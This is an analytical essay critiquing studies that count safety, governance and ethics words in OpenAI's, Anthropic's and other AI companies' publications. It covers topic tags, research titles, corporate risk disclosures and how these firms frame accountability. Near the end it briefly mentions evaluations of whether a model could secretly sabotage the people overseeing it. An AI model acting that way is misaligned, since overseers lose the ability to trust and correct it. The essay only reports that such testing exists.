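A single additional post could have erased the ratio's increase from 2024 to 2025. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* announced voluntary commitments that the White House had coordinated among leading AI companies. It uses "governance" four times, counting the title, and "safe" or "safety" 15 times. If OpenAI had published another post with the same counts in early 2025, the year's ratio would have been 337 to 9, or 37.4, slightly below the ratio for 2024. The increase from 2023 to 2024 is much more robust, since OpenAI would have had to use "governance" 41 more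 times in 2024 to bring the ratio back to its 2023 level.

The same post is about governance from the title on, yet its safety-to-governance ratio is nearly 4, so a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that a developer writes little about governance. A developer could write only about rules for AI and still use "safety" several times as often as "governance", because most of those rules are meant for safety.

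### "Policy" changed its meaning

Counting "policy" as a governance term is reasonable for recent years but not for earlier ones. Most of the 143 mentions in 2017 had the technical sense from reinforcement learning, in phrases such as "train policy" and "policy head". Mentions dropped between 2019 and 2022, and when they recovered, the typical phrases were "safety policy", "usage policy" and "policy proposals". Wilfley and colleagues found the same pattern in the publications, with more than 200 mentions at each end of the period.

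In 2017 OpenAI was a research laboratory that wrote a great deal about training agents. Extending the broad ratio back to that year would therefore give the false impression that the company was deeply concerned with governance and hardly at all with safety.

The recent phrases also differ in meaning. A policy proposal is addressed to governments, so it concerns external governance. A usage policy sets rules for OpenAI's customers. A safety policy is usually the company's own, and the phrase adds one to both sides of the ratio because it contains a safety word and a governance word. The technical meaning had not died out by 2023 either, because OpenAI still trained models with reinforcement learning. The study does not divide the 122 mentions from 2024 by meaning. If only half of them concerned governance in any sense, the ratio for that year would be 687 to 79, or 8.7, instead of 4.9.

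Neither row of the table counts "regulation", "oversight", "audit" or "accountability". A dictionary that included them might well produce a ratio lower than both rows, so the true balance may not lie between them.

### Governance under other names

Some of OpenAI's most explicit writing about governance adds little to the word counts. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Altman wrote with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposes an international authority that could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment. It also says that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits for AI. It adds only three mentions of "governance" to the year's total, including one in the title and one in the subtitle.

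Another post from that year, OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), describes plans to get more public input into the company's decisions about how ChatGPT behaves. Its title is the central question of governance framing, though it contains neither "governance" nor "policy". OpenAI files both posts under "Safety".

*The Power of Inevitability* (Nieborg, Karppi and boyd, 2026), a close reading of OpenAI's rhetoric, supports the same conclusion. It finds that the company emphasizes the need for regulation and often calls for democratic oversight. It also argues that OpenAI presents itself as the authority on AI governance and tells a story about the future that suits its interests. Someone who saw only the 18 mentions from 2024 might conclude that OpenAI had nothing to say about governance, and would then miss this criticism of how the company discusses it.

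Wilfley and colleagues explain the low count of "governance" by arguing that safety absorbed it. Their best evidence is the change in the words used alongside "safety". In 2019 it appeared in "safety gym environment", from Safety Gym, a set of simulations for training agents to avoid dangerous behavior. Between 2020 and 2022 the phrases included "safety bounty" and "safety incident". In 2023 and 2024 "safety risk" and "safety security committee" became common, and by mid-2025 "safety check" and "safety testing" had too. The word's associations had shifted from research problems to procedures and committees. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* fits this account, since its safety principles include developing AI that "promotes democratic ideals".

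The researchers also mapped the phrase clusters described earlier, but the map is much weaker evidence. They plotted the clusters using principal component analysis, which reduces long lists of numbers to a few dimensions. For the publications, the clusters on law and regulation and on governance formed distinct regions. For the web articles, the clusters on safety engineering, governance, security and transparency overlapped, and the researchers concluded that safety was the "gravitational hub" that drew in the others.

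The overlap on the map doesn't show that safety is at the center, because the map could look the same if governance had absorbed safety or if the four subjects had merged. Flattening the data to two dimensions can also create overlap, since groups that are well separated in many dimensions may land on top of one another. The map does support the modest claim that OpenAI separates these subjects less in its web articles than in its research papers. The claim that safety is at the center needs support from the phrases and the counts.

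### Where "ethics" appears

An "ethic-" word occurs in 16 of the 424 web articles, or 3.8%. Eleven of these articles contain one mention and the other five contain two or three, for a total of at most 26 in almost ten years. The article with the highest concentration is a 2024 announcement that OpenAI had appointed Scott Schools as chief compliance officer. It uses the word only because Schools had been "Chief Ethics and Compliance Officer" at Uber. Most of the other mentions are passing phrases, such as "ethical standards" in a post about an AI assistant for clinics and "ethical innovation" in one about child safety.

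Wilfley and colleagues report that safety terms outnumber ethics terms in OpenAI's vocabulary by more than two orders of magnitude. The 2024 figures, 687 for safety and 7 for ethics, give a ratio of about 98, which is a large gap but slightly less than 100 times.

The word is more common in publications. It appears in 31 of the 180 (17.2%), with a higher share among preprints (19.0%) than among documents linked from the website (11.6%). But 24 of the 30 that the researchers read use it three times or fewer. Sometimes it is part of the name of the ETHICS dataset, and sometimes it appears in an example of what a model should refuse, such as forging documents, which one paper labels "illegal or unethical". In other papers it refers loosely to society's norms and values.

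The researchers attribute the difference between 3.8% and 17.2% to audience. They argue that academic readers expect some reference to ethics, while the general public hears about safety instead. They may be right, but document length could also explain the difference, since research papers are longer than web posts and so have more chances to contain any given word. Suppose that "ethics" were no more frequent in papers than in posts, and that a typical paper were as long as five posts. The chance that a post lacks the word is 0.962, so the chance that all five lack it is 0.962 to the fifth power, or about 0.82. The paper would then contain the word about 18% of the time, slightly more than the 17.2% the researchers found, without any difference in how OpenAI addresses the two audiences. The study gives no document lengths, so it can't rule this out.

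The researchers also suggest that working with academics and other partners gives OpenAI stronger incentives to discuss ethics openly. Thirteen of the 30 publications had authors from outside OpenAI, including two of the three publications with the most mentions: *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), with 12, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), with 9.

The 30 publications were chosen because they contain the word, so they can't show whether outside co-authorship makes it more likely to appear. That would require knowing how many of the other 149 publications had outside co-authors. If the share were also about 13 in 30, co-authorship would make no difference to whether the word appears. The remaining evidence is a pattern in three documents, and the third, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), has 11 mentions and no outside co-authors. Subject matter may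 also contribute to the pattern, since broad reports about misuse or trust are likely to attract outside authors and to mention ethics, whether or not those authors add the word.

### Topic tags

OpenAI uses "ethics" more prominently in the tags on its articles than in the articles themselves. In July 2025, the company's Research section had 52 articles tagged "ethics and safety", but only 7 of them used an "ethic-" word in the body. The News section had 38 articles tagged "safety", of which 3 used an "ethic-" word. These News articles included 2 from 2022, 13 from 2023, 10 from 2024 and 11 from the first part of 2025.

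The tags on at least two posts have changed. One is the 2023 post that went from "Safety & Alignment" to "Safety". The other is OpenAI's post on superintelligence, which is now labelled only "Safety" on OpenAI's site. *AI systems + Democracy Maps* (2023), a personal blog entry of 24 May 2023, reproduces the opening of that post two days after it appeared, with the label "Responsible AI, Safety & Alignment". Neither label mentions governance, although the word is in the post's title.

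Wilfley and colleagues read such changes as signaling, by which OpenAI adjusts how the public sees its work. Some evidence points to a more ordinary cause. Longterm Wiki's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* preserves the earlier 2023 post as it stood in March 2026. The visible label is "Safety", but its web address still contains "safety-alignment". OpenAI therefore seems to have renamed a whole category, which would change the label on every post in it at once. Renaming a category is still a choice about presentation, and it doesn't explain why "Responsible AI" disappeared from the post on superintelligence. But dozens of changed tags may reflect a single decision, which researchers should count only once.

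Tags are also poor evidence of how OpenAI described an article in the year it was published. The study recorded tags as they stood in 2025, so OpenAI may have added a "safety" tag to a 2016 post years later.

After the study's cut-off, OpenAI also opened a separate blog for alignment research. A member of its alignment team explained in *Announcing: OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog* that such work was "often too short or informal for the main OpenAI blog". A researcher who repeats the study using only the News and Research sections will miss these posts, and may report a decline in "alignment" that only reflects a change in where OpenAI publishes.

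### Avoiding a word and avoiding a subject

The main problem with the study is that it infers OpenAI's concerns from its vocabulary. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's emphasis on safety endangered its societal and justice-oriented work. But a company can discuss fairness, rights and power at length without using the word "ethics", and OpenAI sometimes does.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* contains no "ethic-" word, but it discusses bias, job displacement, independent audits and how to share the benefits of AI fairly. The 2023 White House commitments contain none either, although OpenAI and the other companies promised in them to study bias, discrimination and threats to privacy. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (October 2024) reported on whether the chatbot answers people differently depending on their names, which can suggest gender or race. All three documents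 use social-impact framing, but a search for "ethics" would miss the first two and provide little information about the third.

The researchers looked for related words such as "bias", "harm" and "discrimination", and reported that these rarely occur together with "ethics". But "ethics" appears at most 26 times on the website, so hardly any word could occur with it often. A more useful test would be to collect the passages that contain the related words and examine what OpenAI says in them.

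Wilfley and colleagues reply that the choice of word determines whose expertise counts. "Safety," they argue, favors engineers and compliance staff, while "ethics" leaves room for affected communities and people who study society. On this view, it matters little that OpenAI writes about bias if it treats bias only as a defect in a model's output for its own staff to measure and fix. They say OpenAI's publications usually treat bias and discrimination in technical or reputational terms.

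Some later evidence supports the researchers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published three months after the study's cut-off, describes months of work to "translate principles into a measurable signal", which is what the researchers object to. But one would also want a company that had promised to be fair to do this work, so that it could find out whether it was. The researchers' argument concerns how OpenAI treats a subject, so it would need a close reading of posts about bias and fairness, not of posts selected for "ethics".

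### From words to ethics-washing

The study also reports that it "identified significant ethics washing". The term usually means using ethical language to gain a reputation without accepting the constraints. By that definition the finding is odd, because a company that writes "ethics" at most 26 times in 424 articles gains little reputation from the word. Wilfley and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include companies that prefer procedural words such as "safety", "trust" and "responsibility" to more political ones. The charge is coherent under this broader definition, but it is about safety language rather than ethical language.

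Either version needs evidence about conduct. Showing that safety language replaces real constraint requires examining the constraints, for example by checking whether OpenAI delayed a release when its tests went badly. The study measured nothing of this kind, and the published version adds no such evidence. The closest it comes is Altman's return as chief executive in November 2023, days after the board had removed him, which the researchers cite as proof that oversight bodies open to pressure are unsound. This is a fair point about OpenAI's board at the time, but it has no connection to the word counts, because a company with the same vocabulary and a stronger board would have produced the same table. The researchers recommend that future work compare OpenAI's statements with its technical practices and its compliance with regulation.

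Their claims about change over time also need care. They write that OpenAI "increasingly omits" an ethics vocabulary and that it "absorbed" ethics into safety and alignment, suggesting that the company once spoke of ethics and then stopped. The website shows no such decline, since "ethics" was extremely rare there throughout and most common in 2024. The publications fit the claim better because the three with the most mentions date from 2018 to 2020, but three documents are weak evidence of a trend.

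## Counts for other companies and other kinds of document

Wilfley and colleagues' counts cover only OpenAI. Other counts cover Anthropic, Google and the rest of the industry. Their results can all be true even where they seem to conflict, because they come from different texts and measure different things. In one count, Anthropic and its chief executive wrote about risk and regulation about eight times as often as OpenAI and its chief executive. In another, safety made up a shrinking share of Anthropic's research posts. Most large listed companies that develop general-purpose AI mentioned discrimination in their corporate documents, but hardly any mentioned misalignment, meaning AI that acts against people's goals. In the research papers of some of the same companies, alignment was a leading subject and work on bias was scarce.

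### Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

In June 2026, the Financial Times published a comparison of what Anthropic and OpenAI had said in public that year. According to Digital Today, the newspaper read official statements, social media posts and contributed articles, including those by Dario Amodei and Sam Altman. Anthropic and Amodei averaged 5 mentions of terms related to risk, safety or regulation per 1,000 words, while OpenAI and Altman averaged 0.6. Both figures are rounded, so the true ratio could be between about 7 and 10.

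The counts for single words also differ widely:

| Word | Anthropic | OpenAI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 336 | 30 | 11.2 |
| Vulnerability | 128 | 10 | 12.8 |
| Safeguard | 121 | 33 | 3.7 |
| All three | 585 | 73 | 8.0 |

These are raw counts, reported without the amount of text each company produced. The rates give a rough minimum for that amount, assuming that the three words belong to the category and that the average is total mentions divided by total words. Anthropic's 585 mentions at 5 per 1,000 words imply at least 117,000 words, and OpenAI's 73 at 0.6 per 1,000 imply at least about 122,000. Any further terms in the category would raise both estimates. With this much text, a single post is unlikely to have produced the gap, although several of Amodei's long essays together might account for a good part of it.

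Some of the gap comes from the year's events. Anthropic's new model Mythos can find serious cybersecurity flaws, and an announcement describing this ability will use "vulnerability" often, mostly about other people's software. Without that word, Anthropic still leads by 7.3 to 1 on the other two. Events also inflated the count for "risk". In February, the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two later fought over the designation in court. Each time Anthropic named the designation, it added a use of "risk" unrelated to the dangers of AI. But even if half of Anthropic's 336 uses came from this dispute, which seems far too many, the company would still have used the word more than five times as often as OpenAI.

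The count appeared shortly after the White House used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's latest model, which Axios covered in *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). If the newspaper's collection included Anthropic's replies to the restriction, they would also have raised the total.

OpenAI's figure looks strangely low next to the earlier counts. Wilfley and colleagues found "risk" 386 times in OpenAI's web articles for 2024, while the Financial Times found it 30 times in almost half of 2026, a pace of little more than 60 a year. OpenAI may now write about risk far less, or the newspaper may have left out many of the pages that Wilfley and colleagues included. If it left out more of OpenAI's safety writing than of Anthropic's, the comparison exaggerates the difference between the two companies.

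None of these problems is large enough to reverse the finding that Anthropic talked more about the dangers of AI and how to control them. But the category merges safety with governance, so the count doesn't show the balance between the two. If Anthropic's 5 mentions per 1,000 words were 4 safety words and 1 governance word, its emphasis ratio would be 4. If they were 2.5 of each, the ratio would be 1, and the headline figure would be the same. The single-word counts don't help, since all three words belong to safety. Amodei argued for legally required testing in his June essay, so governance words may have made up a fair share of the mentions, but the published numbers can't confirm it.

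### Anthropic's research titles up to 2025

An independent analyst instead measured the share of each company's research outputs that concern safety. The analyst collected the titles and dates of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which went back only to 2023. A Google Gemini model used each title to estimate the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. A title counted as safety if its safety probability rounded up to 1. The analyst then fitted a curve for each company to estimate its safety share over time, assuming that the share changed without sudden jumps.

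Anthropic's share fell clearly, OpenAI's rose, and DeepMind's rose slightly. The companies' 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, so it's unclear which company had the highest share by the end. Wide intervals are expected with so few titles. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, and if three of six titles concern safety, a simple 90% interval for the share runs from about 16% to 84%. A fitted curve narrows this interval by using data from neighboring years, but the narrower interval is reliable only if the share changed smoothly.

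A paper's title is also weak evidence of its subject. Anthropic's alignment researchers have published *Subliminal Learning* and *Activation Oracles*, and neither title mentions safety. The rounding rule can make the count of safety papers too low. If the model gave a title a 40% chance of being about safety and a 30% chance for each alternative, the title counted as unrelated to safety, even though safety was its most likely subject.

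The most damaging objection is that the analyst's program missed a large part of Anthropic's safety research, because it did not read a separate blog where Anthropic publishes many alignment posts that appear nowhere else. An incomplete list of the missing items has 15 entries, which is a lot compared with a total of 86, particularly if most of the 15 are recent. Suppose that Anthropic's main site had 30 titles in the latest year and 10 of them, or 33%, were about safety. Adding 15 missing safety posts would raise the share to 25 out of 45, or 56%. If Anthropic gradually moved its alignment posts to the separate blog, the measured share would have fallen even if researchers were doing as much safety work as before. The same objection applies to OpenAI's figure, because OpenAI now has its own alignment blog.

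Even in a complete collection, the safety share of published work would be a poor measure of the safety share of actual work, because companies rarely publish research that would help a rival build a better frontier model. DeepMind also publishes a great deal of science unrelated to its Gemini chatbot. Each such paper lowers its safety share but has no bearing on how carefully the company studies Gemini. At Anthropic, the teams behind products such as the coding tool Claude Code may have started to publish more. The analyst accepted that this could explain the decline, but still concluded that Anthropic's reputation for safety dated mostly from 2023. The titles can't support that conclusion, because they show at most that the mix of posts on Anthropic's main research page changed.

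The two results are compatible. The Financial Times compared two companies' public statements in 2026, while the analyst followed each company's research posts up to 2025. Amodei's personal essays, which probably raised Anthropic's word count, would not have appeared on its research page. A company can add product posts faster than safety posts while its chief executive writes more about danger.

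### What large listed companies acknowledge

Neither count covers more than three companies. Saeri and colleagues covered many more, but with a cruder measure. They coded 539 documents from 200 large listed companies, recording only whether each company acknowledged each of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none. The 13 that develop general-purpose AI acknowledged an average of 8.1 risks, more than any other group. Eleven of the 13 acknowledged discrimination, and two acknowledged misalignment.

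These 13 companies include Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and Tencent, as well as Apple, Samsung, Salesforce, the chipmaker AMD and the telephone operator China Mobile. Saeri and colleagues classified general-purpose AI as the main role of only three of them: Google, Meta and Alibaba. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are missing because they were not listed on a stock exchange. The 15% figure therefore applies mostly to large technology companies that build general-purpose models alongside another business.

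Including OpenAI and Anthropic would not have closed the gap between discrimination and misalignment. If they had acknowledged both risks, as their other writing makes likely, the figures would have been 13 of 15 companies for discrimination (87%) and 4 of 15 for misalignment (27%). These figures would still not have shown how much either company writes about misalignment, because one sentence is enough to count as an acknowledgement. The two companies in the sample that acknowledged misalignment were Google and IBM. The published example for Google comes from its 2024 safety framework, which says that the risk of systems "acting adversarially against humans may require additional Framework components". A remark about possible future work is therefore counted as a "yes", just as years of alignment research would be.

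The choice of documents probably lowered the figure for misalignment. Saeri and colleagues excluded technical documentation, product announcements and model cards, which are reports on individual models. A developer is most likely to describe tests for deception or other misaligned behavior in a model card. However, one of the team's two website searches was for "AI" together with "framework", so it had a good chance of finding developers' published plans for catastrophic risk.

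Annual reports made up 223 of the 539 documents, and they are more likely to cover some risks than others because American companies have to tell investors what might harm the business. A lawsuit over a biased hiring tool clearly qualifies, while the loss of human control over AI is hard to present as a threat to next year's revenue. Saeri and colleagues suggest that companies free to choose which risks they report will include those to their own finances and neglect those that would harm the public.

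The passages quoted in the study support this. NVIDIA's annual report warns that AI products may have undetected "defects and errors, or reflect unintended bias", which treats bias as another product fault. Nine of the 13 developers acknowledged a risk that the study calls "devaluation of human creativity". Apple's passage in this category is about copyrighted material in training data and outputs, although the category's name suggests concern for artists. Only one of the 13 acknowledged that AI might increase inequality or unemployment. The 85% for discrimination is therefore weaker evidence of social-impact framing than it appears, because the study coded the subject of each passage and not whose losses the company had in mind.

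Experts' judgments don't explain the gap either. In a related survey of 272 AI risk specialists, the estimated chance of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 without new precautions was 39.4% for discrimination and 39.3% for misalignment. The experts rated general-purpose developers slightly more responsible for misalignment (4.9 out of 5) than for discrimination (4.6). Across all the risks with usable ratings, there was no clear correlation between the severity experts expected and acknowledgement by the 100 largest companies (−0.16, 95% interval −0.54 to 0.28).

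### Alignment and bias in research papers

The pattern is nearly the reverse in research papers. Strauss and colleagues found that company researchers increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, and left most work on ethics and bias to universities. They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and kept about half of them after a search for words such as "safety", "bias", "evaluation" and "trust". They then used an OpenAI model to filter out roughly two thirds of the rest and to sort the remaining 1,178 papers, all on safety and reliability, into eight categories.

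After the adjustment for shared authorship, Google had 969 of the 1,527 company papers on generative AI (63%) and Microsoft had 369 (24%). OpenAI had 64 and Anthropic 62, or 8% between them. Counts of "corporate" papers therefore mainly reflect the output of Google and Microsoft.

OpenAI and Anthropic matter much more when measured by citations. OpenAI's papers averaged 278 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. This understates OpenAI's influence because the data lack its 2022 paper on training language models with human feedback, which has about 13,000 citations. The OpenAI papers that are in the data have 17,709 citations in total. Including the missing paper would have made alignment still more prominent.

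Safety as a whole was the subject of 255 of the companies' 1,527 papers (17%), compared with 438 of the universities' 3,578 (12%). The dispute is over what kind of safety research the companies did, and the answer depends heavily on the categories. The classifying model had to give each paper a single label. "Alignment" covered work to make AI helpful and harmless, while "Ethics and Bias" covered systemic bias and harm to marginalized groups. A paper on training a chatbot to stop producing racist answers fits both descriptions, and "Alignment" would be a reasonable label for it. Strauss and colleagues report no check of the labels against human coders. They also give three different names for the classifying model, so nobody could repeat the classification exactly.

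*Brainrot* (2026), a paper on which risks the industry puts first, describes the same period differently. It says that discrimination and hate speech have always been a primary safety consideration in the development of generative AI. The disagreement may be largely about how work is labelled. Training models to avoid slurs counts as work on discrimination in *Brainrot*, but Strauss and colleagues may count it as alignment.

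Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for areas where AI in use could do serious harm, and found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. They conclude that companies "severely neglect" these risks. But universities, which have no products to protect, mentioned these areas only slightly more often. Shares calculated from the study's counts also vary from area to area.

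| Subject | Company papers | Share of all company papers | University papers | Share of all university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive features | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |

Companies lagged behind universities on medicine and misinformation, matched them on persuasion, and devoted twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy as universities did. This pattern is consistent with a commercial motive, since customers notice when a chatbot makes things up, but not with a general refusal by companies to study their products' faults.

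The keyword search can include irrelevant papers and miss relevant ones. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers were about safety, so many of them were probably about how to use AI in a hospital or a bank. A search for words such as "hospital" and "clinician" can also miss a paper that mentions only patients. The line between testing and use is also less clear than the study's conclusion suggests. Strauss and colleagues had two AI models look more closely at the papers on testing, and the models classified between 15% and 35% of them as dealing substantively with systems already in use. The share was about the same for companies and universities.

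Strauss and colleagues found no papers from companies or universities on addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them. *Brainrot* still described addiction as an overlooked risk in May 2026, along with the loss of skills among people who rely on AI.

These figures are a baseline from early 2025, before most of the recent growth in AI agents. The AI Disclosures Project, the group behind the study, lists later reports on securities disclosure and technical protocols on its *Research & Publications* page. The closest newer comparison is by Silva and Oduro, whose dataset of 69,290 conference papers runs to the end of 2025 but does not separate companies from universities. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics. A narrow technical focus is therefore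 common across safety research, and a company's papers can show it even if the company never decided to avoid social questions.

### Comparing the documents

Google, Meta and Microsoft are in both Saeri and colleagues' sample and Strauss and colleagues', so differences between companies can't fully explain the contrast between the two studies. Different people within a company write for different readers. Lawyers and finance staff help to write annual reports, where a biased product is a liability. Researchers write papers for other researchers, who reward progress on alignment and testing. Someone who read only the annual reports would think that large developers worried about discrimination and ignored misalignment, the opposite of what the papers alone would suggest.

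No company appears in all four counts, so readers cannot compare a single developer's executive essays, research and investor reports. A better study would collect every kind of document from one company for the same year and apply the same dictionary to each. It would show how much of the apparent difference between companies comes from comparing different kinds of document.

Only two of the counts measure governance separately. Three of Saeri and colleagues' 13 developers acknowledged "governance failure", meaning that rules and oversight are not keeping up with AI, but some of the passages under that label are technical, such as one in which Microsoft describes the limits of current AI evaluations. None of the 13 acknowledged the concentration of power among those who control AI, or the pressure to release unsafe systems to stay ahead. In Strauss and colleagues' data, policy and governance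 was consistently a low priority for company researchers.

This evidence agrees with the word counts for OpenAI, but it is limited because companies mostly set out their views on governance in essays, policy agendas and submissions to governments, few of which appear in a collection of research papers. A company is also unlikely to warn shareholders in its annual report that it may become too powerful. OpenAI warned the public in *Our principles* that a handful of companies might end up controlling superintelligence, but if it had been a listed company, a researcher who read only its annual report might have missed this concern.

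| Count | Texts | Unit | Period | Main result | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | Statements, social media posts and articles by Anthropic, OpenAI and their chief executives | Word | January to June 2026 | 5 mentions per 1,000 words for Anthropic, 0.6 for OpenAI | Anthropic talked more about risk and regulation combined |
| Title classification | 378 research outputs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Title | 2016 to 2025, with later starts for Anthropic and DeepMind | Anthropic's safety share fell and OpenAI's rose | The mix of work on the companies' main research pages changed |
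| Saeri and colleagues | 539 documents from 200 listed companies | Company, yes or no for each risk | Early 2026 | 11 of 13 developers acknowledged discrimination and 2 acknowledged misalignment | Which risks large listed companies name at all |
| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 papers from five companies and six universities | Paper and citation | January 2020 to March 2025 | Company work centered on alignment and testing | What company researchers published up to early 2025, with Google and Microsoft supplying most of the papers |

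## How company documents describe governance as part of safety

De and colleagues closely read their 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rather than counting words. They found that the companies treat governance as part of safety, but mostly as internal committees, expert advice and limited regulation. The companies spread responsibility for safety widely and seldom specify who must answer for harm after it happens.

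### How the researchers read the documents

De and colleagues chose the three companies because their chatbots are widely used. They dropped Microsoft because most of its pages addressed business customers. Their seven search words were harm, trust, safety, transparency, accountability, mitigation and responsibility, and they used the top 25 results for each company. They finished collecting data in July 2025.

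The researchers coded the documents in three passes. In the structural pass, they labeled each passage by topic, with codes such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations". Two of them tested these codes by separately coding random samples, and one then coded everything. In the detailed pass, they looked at how the companies made their points, with codes such as "Cautious Innovation" and "Metaphors". In the synoptic pass, they compared the results of the first two and looked for assumptions and omissions in the texts.

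OpenAI's statement that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" illustrates the difference. It would be coded structurally as a passage about testing and risk, and in detail as presenting safety as a process that never ends. The synoptic question is what this implies, for example that people should expect some failures after release.

The choice of search words shaped the results. Six of the seven are common in writing about safety, and none is "regulation", "liability" or "rights", so a page on antitrust or surveillance law could easily have fallen outside the top 25. The researchers also don't report how many of the 75 documents contain each theme, so the "mostly" in their main finding is a reader's judgment.

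The documents come from a single round of collection but date from different periods. Many of the Google quotations come from the company's white paper *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance*. Biometric Update's *White paper lays out Google position on government involvement in AI* covered it in early 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT's release, so the white paper is weak evidence of how Google talks about generative AI.

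### Responsibility and accountability

De and colleagues use "responsibility" to mean a forward-looking duty to prevent harm, which many people can share. Following the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, they define accountability as the obligation to explain and justify harm that has already occurred.

Suppose a chatbot tells a man that he can safely take twice the maximum dose of a painkiller, and he ends up in the hospital. The developer was responsible for testing the model on medical questions, the man had some responsibility to check with a pharmacist, and health officials were perhaps responsible for publishing guidance. Accountability begins afterward, when the man asks why the model gave that answer, whether anyone had reported the same mistake before, and who will pay for his treatment. He can count on answers only if a particular organization owes them to him and someone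 has the power to make it respond.

The companies write a great deal about responsibility. OpenAI writes in its charter that "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is normally a legal obligation to put someone else's interests first, and the beneficiary can sue if the other party breaks it. Humanity has no obvious way to sue OpenAI, so OpenAI is using a term that implies accountability to state a responsibility. Google asks governments and civil society for guidance, places developers "at the frontline of defense from bad actors", and gives users duties through a policy on prohibited uses. It also promises to "lead on and help shape" accountability, but leaves open whether the rules it helps write will bind it.

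In its white paper, Google argues that governments should leave general liability law alone until thorough research shows that existing contract and tort law has failed. It also suggests that they consider liability caps, and safe harbors that protect companies meeting set conditions, in fields where the fear of lawsuits might discourage useful innovation. A cap could leave the man in the example with less than his treatment cost. De and colleagues call accountability in the companies' documents "ambiguously defined", which is not quite right for Google. Its position is clear enough to dispute, and the dispute would be over whether victims should bear that cost.

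Some of the silence about blame also has an innocent explanation. Companies facing lawsuits have good legal reasons not to volunteer answers, and liability depends more on contracts and court rulings than on blog posts.

De and colleagues add in their conference slides that the language of shared participation "creates leeway for 'mistakes'". OpenAI's remark about the limits of what it can learn in the lab can have a similar effect, because a company that has said it will learn from real-world use can present a later injury as a lesson. But the remark is also true, and a developer that promised to catch every problem before release would be misleading the public. Critics can fairly ask OpenAI to also say what it owes to people who get hurt while it learns.

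### Committees, experts and "surgical" rules

The companies are most specific about governance when they describe their own. OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee "responsible for making recommendations on critical safety and security decisions". Four board members led the committee when it was formed, including Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would review. The announcement also named senior technical staff and several former national security officials, including a retired general. De and colleagues interpret these names as a claim to authority. They may be right, but outsiders would also want to know who sits on such a committee. The word "recommendations" matters more, because a committee that can only recommend cannot block a release by itself.

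Anthropic's announcement of a new member of its Long-Term Benefit Trust has a similar gap. The new trustee describes the Trust as a way to "help Anthropic's leadership navigate critical decisions". This description leaves unclear whether the Trust can overrule the executives or only advise them, which its legal documents do specify.

On external governance, De and colleagues emphasize a line from Anthropic's 2024 post *The case for targeted regulation*, that rules should be "as surgical as possible", and cite it as an example of resistance to regulatory constraints. In the full post, however, this is the last of three requests. The first is that the law should require companies to publish their safety policies and the results of risk tests on each new generation of models, with some way to verify what they publish. Anthropic points out that the public currently cannot check whether any AI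 company, including Anthropic, follows its own policy. De and colleagues acknowledge that companies support enforceable transparency rules, but they give this support little weight in their interpretation.

The post supports their argument better in another respect. Anthropic limits its proposal to catastrophic risks and explains in a Q&A that deepfakes and child safety fall outside it. The proposal also contains no binding rule on discrimination or surveillance. When a company describes governance as part of safety, the rules it proposes may be real, but they tend to cover only the hazards it has in mind.

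### Analogies with nuclear power and aviation

In a post about sabotage evaluations, which test whether a model could secretly undermine the people overseeing it, Anthropic writes that nuclear power stations have "continuous radiation monitoring and regular site inspections" and new aircraft go through extensive flight tests, and that it is "no different for AI systems".

Most people accept that airplanes are dangerous when they fail, that testing makes them safe enough to use, and that nobody should skip the tests. If AI is similar, as the analogy suggests, its developers should test it too. But in aviation, the manufacturer does much of the testing, while a public authority decides whether the plane may carry passengers. Anthropic applies the idea of testing to AI without specifying who makes the final decision. A reader who assumes there will be a regulator will see an argument for outside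 inspection. Another may picture Anthropic's own researchers as the inspectors, since they designed the tests that the post describes.

Google's white paper lists five precedents: genetic engineering, in vitro fertilization (IVF), nuclear technology, space exploration and the industrial chemicals known as PCBs. According to De and colleagues, these show how voluntary and international norms reduced risks while enabling innovation. But the list supports public rules at least as well as voluntary ones. Genetic engineering fits the description, since scientists met at Asilomar in the 1970s and agreed to restrict their own experiments. In the IVF example, however, governments set the limit on embryo research. PCBs are also an awkward precedent for self-regulation. By Google's account, manufacturers began making them in the 1920s, researchers later found them to be toxic pollutants, and the United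 States banned their production in 1978.

Google suggests that researchers should agree on standard safety records, like those used in airline maintenance, that would be enough to show due diligence. These records would help an investigator find out what went wrong, and would help a company defend itself in court by showing that it had followed every step.

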